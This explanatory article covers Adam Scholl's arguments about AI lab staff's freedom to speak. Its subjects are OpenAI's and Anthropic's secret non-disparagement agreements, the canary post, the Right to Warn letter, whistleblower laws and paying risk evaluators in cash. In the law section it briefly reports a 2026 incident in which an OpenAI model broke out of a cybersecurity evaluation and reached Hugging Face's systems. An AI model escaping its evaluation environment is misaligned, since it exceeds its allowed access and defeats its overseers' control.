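# Adam Scholl on lab employees' freedom to speak and AI companies' safety claims

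## OpenAI's exit agreements and the attempt to find out who was still bound

Adam Scholl writes on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long debated the risks of advanced AI, and on related sites. Many of his comments there are about whether people outside a leading AI company can believe what it tells them about safety. In 2019 he worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* lists him among the staff who would answer readers' questions. In an older comment, Scholl wrote that he did not work in machine learning or do safety research. He therefore argues as an outsider, mostly about incentives and evidence.

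A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its staff know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing, which tests they skipped for lack of time, and whether a manager overrode an objection. Outsiders can read what the company publishes and try the models it releases, but for the rest they depend on current and former employees. Scholl has also argued that AI companies have little incentive to admit how dangerous their position may be. If he is right, it matters a good deal whether insiders are free to contradict their employer, and whether the public can tell that they are.

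Two kinds of contract term restrict what lab employees can say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. A former employee who describes an internal safety test that went badly would breach a non-disclosure agreement, however neutral the description. If the same person called the company's public safety report inadequate, they would reveal no secret and breach only a non-disparagement clause. Companies have an ordinary reason for non-disclosure agreements, which protect trade secrets. Non-disparagement clauses are harder to justify at a company whose product may endanger the public.

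### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement contained both restrictions. In the passage that Willison reproduces on his blog, Piper wrote that the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay.

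Piper published the documents, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the end of that month, reprinted extracts. In them, the employee promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever" and not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A breach made the employee liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit in the quoted text, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost its writer more than they owned.

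Departing employees risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign. OpenAI was worth some $80 billion at the time, and its employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity, according to Piper's follow-up report, as reposted on the website North County Cruisers. The blogger Hasnain quotes the separation letter from the same report: a leaver with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

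Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told employees in a message, also quoted by Hasnain, that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. The leaked papers cast doubt on both accounts. Kwon's signature was on the separation letter. According to Business Insider, Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation documents for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, which gave the company very wide powers. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know about the provision. A signature on incorporation papers is weaker evidence of that than a signature on the letter would be, though it does show that the powers had formal approval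 from senior leadership.

OpenAI then announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and free former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. The letters it sent to notify former staff differed. One version stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, which left the duty of secrecy in place.

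### The canary proposal

Hundreds of people had left OpenAI, many of them for jobs elsewhere in AI, and nobody outside the company knew which of them had signed exit agreements or which signatories OpenAI had since released from them. On 30 May 2024, the LessWrong user aysja (2024) tried to find out in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. An audio version issued under the post's original date credits only aysja, but the text uses "we" throughout, and Scholl defended the post in the comments.

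Using some data from AI Watch, a project that tracks people working in the field, aysja compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreement. The estimate rests on the inference that most would have given in to such pressure. Only three people had publicly reported their release when the post went up, and five by its last edit. At least four other former employees were already known not to be bound. Daniel Kokotajlo had received the agreement and refused it, while Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger either had not signed it or had never received it.

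aysja was most alarmed by the jobs some of these people had gone on to. The first version of the post listed at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations, the tests meant to show whether a model is dangerous. It named nine in senior positions. aysja argued that people with a legal duty not to criticise OpenAI can hardly be trusted to evaluate or regulate it, and that a secret duty is worse because colleagues and the public cannot take it into account. aysja therefore invited people on the list to say publicly if they were free of such a duty.

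Four of the nine names came off after people replied. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that they had never signed. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed, and reported that OpenAI had recently released her. Five names stayed:

| Name | Position given in the post |
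|---|---|
| Bilva Chandra | Senior AI policy advisor, NIST (the US standards agency) |
| Charlotte Stix | Head of governance, Apollo Research |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AI Safety Institute |
| Paul Christiano | Head of safety, US AI Safety Institute |

Being on the list is not evidence that any of them had signed. Three of the four people who answered had not, which suggests the total of 500 may also be too high. But people who never signed had the least to fear from answering, so the four are a poor sample of the nine.

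The name "canary" comes from the warrant canary, a statement some internet and telephone companies published saying that they had never received a secret surveillance order. The US National Security Agency can require a provider to hand over a client's data and forbid it to tell anyone. If a company received such an order, it deleted the statement, and attentive readers inferred that an order had arrived.

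A non-disparagement canary is a former employee's public statement that they are not bound by a non-disparagement agreement. It requires no earlier statement, and it affects other people. In one commenter's example, if Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them and Alice does not, her silence becomes more conspicuous.

Another commenter pointed out that warrant canaries rely on the US government's limited power to compel speech, especially false speech, and that private contracts may have no such limit. A company could perhaps write a clause requiring former staff to deny being bound. The commenter still expected the scheme to work against the existing agreements, since it is hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for not offering a false denial, but thought that future contracts might be written to prevent it.

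### How much a silence reveals

How conspicuous Alice's silence becomes depends on how many free people would bother to speak. An illustration with invented numbers makes this plain. Take 1,000 former employees, of whom 500 are still bound and 500 are free, so that the chance that any one of them is bound starts at 50%. Assume that bound people never claim to be free, and let *s* be the share of free people who speak up. Then

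P(bound, given silence) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *s*)) = 1 / (2 − *s*).

If 5% of the free people speak, 25 do so and 975 people stay silent. Of the silent, 500 are bound, or about 51%, which tells an observer almost nothing because 50% of the whole group was bound to begin with. If 80% of the free people speak, 400 do so and 600 people stay silent, of whom the 500 bound people make up about 83%. Each further statement from a free person makes the remaining silences more informative, but a handful of statements does very little, so the canary depends on many free people speaking.

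The starting estimate also matters. If an observer has good reason to think that only one person in ten is still bound, a person's silence raises the probability that they are bound to 10.5% when 5% of free people speak, and to about 36% when 80% do.

### The argument over who had been released

Much of the dispute in the comments can be read as being about those two quantities. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that he had a financial interest in the company and had until recently been under one of the agreements, thought that most of the problem was now moot because OpenAI had retracted the contract. He offered several reasons why so few people had mentioned it. Some legal ambiguity remained, and the company had other ways to retaliate. Some people were still deciding what they wanted to say. Most did not want to attach their names to a controversy, and most did not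 want to disparage a former employer anyway, so they did not consider their own release newsworthy.

Another former employee supplied a stranger reason. OpenAI had released this person, who had worked there in 2017, from the non-disparagement term but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. Announcing the release would have meant admitting that there had been something to be released from. The employee wrote to the company's human resources department for permission, got it, and only then commented. (In a later reply the same person cleared up a point of chronology. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017 and this employee had no equity, so the lifelong clause is older than the threat to equity, which Kwon dated to 2019.)

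Piper joined the thread and said she was "quite confident" that the release was wide. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before OpenAI's announcement, and all of them later told her they had been released. They had nothing obvious in common that would explain why OpenAI might have chosen them. Many others had since told her the same. Nobody had contacted her to report being left out, although she was an obvious person to tell and could take anonymous messages. She also thought a selective release would have been unpopular, hard to hide and of little use to a company already under heavy criticism. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the letter, but in every case she knew of they could get a release by asking. The exceptions were the mutual agreements, which covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the people who had left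 to lead Anthropic.

The half a dozen private confirmations are better evidence than the count of public statements. If Piper was right that nearly everyone was free, then five announcements from some 500 people put *s* at around 1%, and at that rate silence is practically no evidence that someone was still bound. The count would look the same if she was wrong and most people were still bound. The private confirmations came from people whom OpenAI had no reason to favour, so they are evidence against a narrow release.

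In *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl agreed that it was unsurprising for few rank-and-file employees to make statements. But he was surprised by the silence of people in policy and evaluation jobs, because an active non-disparagement obligation seemed to him "clearly disqualifying for most such roles", and he would have expected anyone in such a post to want to clear the matter up. In the illustration's terms, he expected *s* to be much higher for this group than for former staff in general.

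The record partly supports him. Four of the nine people named in the first version answered, a far higher rate than among the 500, so asking people by name evidently works better than a general appeal. Silence is still only weak evidence that someone was bound. If the chance that a given one of the remaining five was bound started at 50%, silence would raise it to about 64%; if it started at 10%, silence would raise it to about 17%. Those probabilities justify asking, but not treating a particular official as compromised.

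There is a different reason to think Jack Clark might still have been bound. OpenAI's general release did not extend to mutual agreements, and both Piper and Hilton thought those agreements probably covered people who had left OpenAI for Anthropic. Whether Clark had one was still a guess.

### What the clause covered, and what else keeps critics quiet

Hilton's other objection was to the post's reading of the contract. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* described a promise to refrain from anything that might make OpenAI less valuable, which a regulator who had signed it would break by proposing a costly rule. Hilton thought this a wild misreading, and believed the term on "interference" was there to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them. A co-author of the post replied that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that damages a business, and that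 the wording was broad enough to include the company's valuation, but conceded that this was not a lawyer's opinion. On 1 June the co-authors left the original sentences in place but added a note that set out Hilton's reading, said they were not confident he was wrong, and promised to update the post if they came to agree with him.

The quoted text supports Hilton's reading on this point. The term lists OpenAI's relationships with employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors and investors, which looks like a list of people one might poach. But the ban on disparaging statements is in a separate sentence, and his reading doesn't affect it. A civil servant drafting a rule that happened to cost OpenAI money would probably have been safe, while the lead author of an evaluation that made OpenAI look worse than its competitors would have had more to worry about.

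Hilton doubted that even this mattered much in practice, because most policy and evaluation jobs don't involve criticising companies in public, and people who hold them have their own reasons to avoid looking partisan. He accepted that issuing such agreements so widely and secretly was "highly inappropriate", and that it did more harm when the signatory was more prominent. Others in the thread thought people had already breached trust by taking positions of public responsibility without mentioning what they had signed.

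One commenter objected that it was unfair to accuse any individual without evidence that the agreement had influenced them. Someone replied by asking how anyone could get such evidence, when a person who keeps to the agreement merely appears to have nothing critical to say. The commenter described a possible case in which someone in a position of trust has to give a judgement on OpenAI, says something bland, and later turns out to have known of a problem that ordinary confidentiality would have let them mention. That standard is fair for blaming a person but too demanding for deciding whether to trust an office, where the usual practice is to require disclosure of a conflict of interest (a personal stake that could bias a judgement made on others' behalf) without waiting for proof of harm.

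Barnes's account is the most informative in the thread, since she had signed the agreement and then gone on to evaluate models professionally. *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT*, a prediction market that a reader opened on the names in the post, connects the comment to her. She had assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later legal advice suggested that it was unlikely to be enforceable. She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict with METR's work, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take it back. As far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. Signing probably still had some effect, because she wanted to be known for keeping her agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Her release came in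 an informal email, although the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides.

Yet Barnes did not think that researchers spoke freely. She and many others had felt unable to share honest criticism of the labs beyond a small circle of people they trusted, and she attributed this mainly to causes other than non-disparagement clauses. Confidentiality agreements already forbid criticism that draws on what a person saw inside a lab, so the non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information. Labs can also lose interest in collaborating with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, or make life harder for their colleagues. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than advocates. Retracting the non-disparagement clauses would not remove these constraints, and a former employee could truthfully post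 a canary while all of them still applied.

This is one person's testimony, and people sometimes misjudge what has influenced them. It still shows the main limit of the canary, which can establish that someone is free to discuss public facts but not whether they may reveal anything new. Barnes wanted labs to drop non-disparagement terms and to protect staff who report safety concerns, even when that means disclosing confidential information. Days later, current and former lab employees made the same complaint in the open letter known as "Right to Warn". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories objected, among other things, to OpenAI's exit terms.

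She also favoured Christiano's idea that a lab mark certain public statements as "underlined". Its employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions to these statements, and the lab would have to display them alongside. Her example was a promise to pause development at a given level of capability until certain safeguards are in place. Current employees, who would not appear on any list of former staff, are best able to tell whether the company means to keep such a promise.

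## The Right to Warn letter and what lab employees may now say

On 4 June 2024, five days after the canary post, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

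The signatories argued that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to tell governments what they know about the risks of their systems, and no duty to tell the public. Until governments supervise these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that may be ignoring them. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated, so a researcher who believes a lab is about to release a dangerous model may have no offence to report.

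They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
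4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories qualified the request about confidential information by accepting that staff should first use a company's anonymous process once it had an adequate one. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to go to the public.

A former employee can post a canary without anyone's permission, whereas the letter's requests needed the companies' agreement. But the signatories also asked for protection for staff who disclose confidential information, which a canary can't provide. Scholl did not sign the letter, and no comment by him on it is known, so the comparison isn't his, and the canary post is not enough to count him as a supporter.

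In *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, one critic of the letter thought the former employees should simply speak out and accept the consequences, since clever people can always find something else to do. Kokotajlo had come close to doing that when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Few people will risk that much, and the public has an interest in hearing from those who won't. Sherwood News expected people who already doubted the danger to see the letter as another alarm without compelling evidence. That complaint is fair, because the letter describes no particular incident, but the agreements its signatories objected to could have kept them from describing one. Readers couldn't tell whether the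 signatories were withholding something serious or had nothing specific to report.

### Anthropic's secret agreements

Within weeks, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he was confident of this from private information. He believed the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to sign. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. An Anthropic employee replied that their own contract contained nothing like this. Another commenter pointed out that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their clause until they were leaving.

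Nanda then confirmed that he had signed such an agreement. He had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and received a cash payment as part of the deal. He had no equity that the company could threaten to take away, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. When the discussion began, he asked the company to release him, and it did. Once released, he had little disparaging to say, though he worried about Anthropic's willingness to push AI capabilities forward. But when he signed the Right to Warn letter, the agreement still barred him from disparaging Anthropic and from mentioning that he had promised not to.

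Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company, and Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was Anthropic's official position. McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US, and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

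McCandlish also regretted that some earlier agreements "were unclear" on whether people could disclose them. Habryka suggested this was "a straightforward lie", since the agreements he had seen clearly required signatories to keep them secret. aysja, Scholl's co-author on the canary post, objected that McCandlish had not addressed either the secrecy or the financial pressure. Nanda published the wording of his own agreement, which clearly bound both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. He thought McCandlish might not have known about it, and we can't tell from one contract how explicit the others were. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone could now talk about theirs. Habryka still wanted a plain statement that Anthropic had asked employees to sign them.

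So the company's first account did not match at least one contract, and outsiders could check the account only because a former employee was free to quote the contract.

Departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned, while Anthropic's severance terms offered extra money to people who could refuse it and keep what they had. The pressure to sign was therefore much weaker at Anthropic, though secrecy hid its agreements from outsiders just as well. A commenter with a startup reported that both clauses appeared in severance templates from a leading law firm and from an investor, which makes carelessness a plausible explanation. Nanda's agreement also had exceptions for reporting crimes and regulatory breaches, and for disclosures that British employment law protects.

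McCandlish's promise not to enforce the terms over safety is close to what the letter's signatories wanted, since they too asked only for freedom to make criticisms about risks. People could still dispute what counts as a safety concern, such as whether a complaint that the company lobbied against regulation is about safety or politics. Nanda asked whether Anthropic meant to enforce the agreements on other subjects. Anthropic released him completely, but he thought its position on other people was unclear.

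### What the law protects

Legal protections for whistleblowers are harder to withdraw than a company's promises. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects whistleblowers at companies that train the most powerful models. Congress has been considering a broader bill. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive, from 2019, to people who report breaches of the Act.

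| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees when they report a breach of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, among others |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law in listed areas |
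| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act | The employer and public authorities; the public in some circumstances |
| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Yes; the AI Act extension was due to apply from August 2026 |

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing protected reports or using contracts to prevent them, according to the text on FindLaw. Its limits lie mostly in its definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying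 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that an attack directed by a human falls outside this definition however large it is. In New York, by contrast, an employee can be protected for reporting a significant danger to a single person.

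It is also unclear which employees may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI thinks the wording might cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Contractors have no protection, although labs often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it do harmful things).

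SB 53 also bars companies with annual revenue above $500 million from publishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks. This may be the law's most useful rule for outsiders deciding whether to believe a lab. Any employee with reasonable cause to think their company has broken it can report this with legal protection. As with the "underlined statements" that Barnes favoured, staff can contradict the company's public claims, but they have to do so in a report to the authorities or inside the company, and the public may never hear of it. In January 2026, LawAI wrote that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both the law's revenue and computing power thresholds. More companies probably meet them now.

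The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. An employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe the kind of dispute where this rule would help. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't establish who is right. Her concerns would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk, so she would have needed to point to a breach of law to use SB 53's rule.

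The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley and five other U.S. senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect a person who reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, and the bill would remove much of that doubt. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons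 proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would stop a lab from asking its staff not to criticise it in public. Both override contracts only where an employee makes a protected report, which does not include telling a journalist or posting online. The EU directive also protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. This comes closest to the signatories' request about confidential information, but the directive does little for an employee in San Francisco.

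### What the labs allow in practice

Of the letter's requests, the law has done the most to meet the one for an anonymous channel. Both companies had something similar in 2024. OpenAI had a hotline, according to Sherwood News, and Anthropic's staff could use an outside platform to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on testing and safeguards. An Anthropic employee said on LessWrong that reports went to McCandlish, or to the board if the person reporting didn't trust him. The board's contact was Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commenters noted the problem this posed for anyone with a complaint about Dario, and the employee agreed to suggest another board member.

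SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter, leaving out any whom a report accuses. It doesn't require a route to an independent organisation, which the signatories also wanted.

Open criticism has become much more common, though no law protects it. In 2024 no current OpenAI employee put their name to the letter. By the autumn of 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described researchers who regularly challenged their employers on social media. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Curi attributes this freedom partly to the labs' fierce competition for a small number of top researchers. If that is right, the competition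 protects the people who are hardest to replace, and a junior evaluator can't count on it.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary by three supporters of whistleblowers, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. They replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Wang said that an IT error had led her to open an executive's email by accident, and that she reported it within minutes. Korbak had been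 a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

The companies do have a case for confidentiality. Details of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors, and a description of its weaknesses could help an attacker. Managers may also share bad news less widely if they expect it to leak. According to Curi, OpenAI held that the three had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. The letter's signatories accepted much of this reasoning when they agreed to protect trade secrets and try internal routes first. It justifies limits on what staff reveal and to whom, but not a secret ban on criticism.

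Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the three shared and what their instructions were, and OpenAI had published no further evidence when Koch wrote. OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule if they ignored clear procedures, but if Balesni's account is accurate, it punished contact with the people who are supposed to check its claims. Either way, colleagues who work with outside evaluators now have a reason to tell them less. The signatories wanted staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists one among the protected recipients. LawAI finds that SB 53 also does not protect evaluators from retaliation if they report a lab or help a government investigate it.

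## Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of equity

Protection from retaliation helps employees who have already decided to raise an alarm. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short LessWrong post of 7 September 2024, Scholl worried about the earlier stage, when employees are still making up their minds. He focused on risk evaluators, the people in a lab who help judge whether a model is safe to build or release.

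Labs pay nearly all their staff, including risk evaluators, substantially in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the lab stopped building and releasing new models, so an evaluator who judges a model too dangerous to release is recommending something that may cost them a lot of money. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and proposed paying evaluators in cash instead. He considered this a basic measure. Early debates about AI risk had focused on elaborate schemes, such as confining an AI to a sealed box where it could only answer questions, but labs were now failing at much simpler things.

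How far the equity would fall in value depends on what the lab stops doing, and skipping one release may make little difference. Shareholders also have some reason to want safe products, because a model that cheated customers or caused a disaster would lower the share price. But a share can't fall below zero, however much damage a model does to people outside the company. Equity therefore gives an evaluator a financial reason to care about harm only up to the point where it would ruin the company.

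A reader asked whether Scholl meant all staff or only a few. Scholl replied that evaluators were a much smaller group. He wasn't sure who had the most influence over these judgements, but he named "company leadership and safety staff/red-teamers" as the most obvious examples. He had heard that even they received equity, and job listings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI seemed to confirm this. Including the leadership makes the proposal much more ambitious, because executives decide how to act on the evidence that red-teamers supply.

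### Objections to the proposal

One commenter had raised a similar idea with various people and passed on the best objection they had heard. An evaluator with equity who calls for a halt is visibly giving up money, which makes the warning more credible. Colleagues may also accept a painful decision more readily from someone who is paid as they are and whom they see as one of their own. The commenter didn't endorse the objection and thought labs should ideally pay evaluators in cash.

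aysja found the objection backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take actions that it has preferably fixed in advance. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or on how much the warning cost them, the company's way of managing risk is already broken. The commenter agreed, but expected labs to go on working with broken systems and wanted to know what would help in the meantime.

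Each side is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and equity makes an evaluator slower to warn in every case.

| | Evaluator with cash pay | Evaluator with equity |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if the model is dangerous | 90% | 60% |
| Warns if the model is safe | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 69% | 88% |
| Chance of danger after an all-clear | 3% | 9% |

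The warning from the evaluator with equity is more convincing, but this evaluator misses four in ten dangerous models, while the one paid in cash misses one in ten. The risk that remains after an all-clear is about three times as high when the evaluator has equity. Outsiders mostly hear all-clears, because labs release far more models than they publicly cancel, so the less reliable all-clears probably matter more to them than the more convincing warnings.

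The credibility argument is also stronger inside a lab than outside it. In a later thread, a commenter imagined an employee telling colleagues that a decision was bad for everyone's equity, including the employee's own. The public can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, and many people believe that labs talk about extinction because it is good for business. They would find a person with no stake easier to trust.

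Cost was the next objection. A commenter estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand people would take some $600 million a year. Others replied that OpenAI could probably raise such a sum, and that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations anyway. If a lab had 30 evaluators who each received $600,000 a year in equity, the bill would be

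30 × $600,000 = $18 million a year.

For comparison, Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even the $18 million overstates the expense, because the company would keep the shares it would otherwise have given evaluators and could sell them to investors.

This calculation leaves out growth in the company's value. Someone who expects that value to double won't accept $600,000 in cash as a fair exchange for $600,000 in shares, so a lab might have to pay a premium or lose good evaluators to other teams. Even if the lab doubled the cash, the cost would be only $36 million.

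The commenter who had made the estimate accepted the point about numbers but raised a practical difficulty. A lab would have to define exactly who evaluates risk and who makes the final decision, and people would find it harder to move in and out of those jobs. The commenter thought labs ought to define these roles anyway. Outsiders would then also know whose judgement they are relying on.

Readers suggested other ways to pay evaluators. One proposed giving them nothing until events proved them right, then awarding a huge prize. Another reader replied that this would exclude competent people without other income, and that those who accepted might be getting paid by somebody else. Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and improved the world enormously. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and the holder would still gain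 nothing from a decision never to build the technology.

### Carlsmith's reply

The same question came up about a particular person in November 2025, when Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a large philanthropic funder, where he had led research on AI risk. He was going to help design the document that sets out the intended character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He gave a double-digit percentage chance that this kind of technology would destroy humanity's future. He also acknowledged that equity could distort his judgement, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

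Scholl asked Carlsmith in the comments why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl thought one of the most basic precautions for a job like this was to make sure you wouldn't lose "huge sums of money" if you found further training or deployment unsafe. Carlsmith had mentioned that he already owned shares in other AI companies. Ideally, Scholl would have liked people with influence over risk assessments to sell such shares too, but he considered them a smaller problem, since lab employees have much more influence over their own company's value.

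Carlsmith accepted that equity creates a real conflict of interest. It could bias a person's beliefs, and it could also lead them to knowingly put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He thought this applied to all staff, especially leaders, who have the most equity and influence. Refusing equity would do a lot to remove the conflict, and would let outsiders see that it was gone.

He planned to take the equity anyway, at least for now. The amount was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate some of it, and he was open about wanting the rest for his own security, his family, and the freedom to choose later jobs and fund his own projects. He was also unsure what general rule would be best. He would keep thinking about it as he learned the job, and might give up the equity later.

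Most of these are reasons not to take a large pay cut, which is what refusing equity would have meant for Carlsmith. They are much weaker objections to Scholl's proposal, under which the company would pay the same value in cash. Carlsmith himself distinguished paying safety staff equally in cash from paying them less, which might push people who care about both safety and money towards making models more capable. The exchange therefore supports handling the matter through company policy, since few individuals will refuse equity on their own if they must bear the whole loss of pay.

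Carlsmith also pointed out that a cash salary can bias people, since an employee may keep quiet to avoid annoying the person who pays it. Scholl's proposal doesn't address this. But evaluators with equity also have a salary to lose. Paying them in cash instead removes the additional loss they would take if the company heeded a warning and its value fell, and doesn't change their risk of being fired. A lab could reduce that risk separately by guaranteeing evaluators a long severance payment. It would also have to avoid anything like OpenAI's old threat to take back vested equity.

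Another Anthropic employee in the thread doubted that equity mattered much. They had argued internally for things that would cost the company money and couldn't remember ever thinking about their shares. They believed friends, colleagues and a stable, high-status job influenced them far more. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that sways them. The employee agreed that outsiders were entitled to be sceptical.

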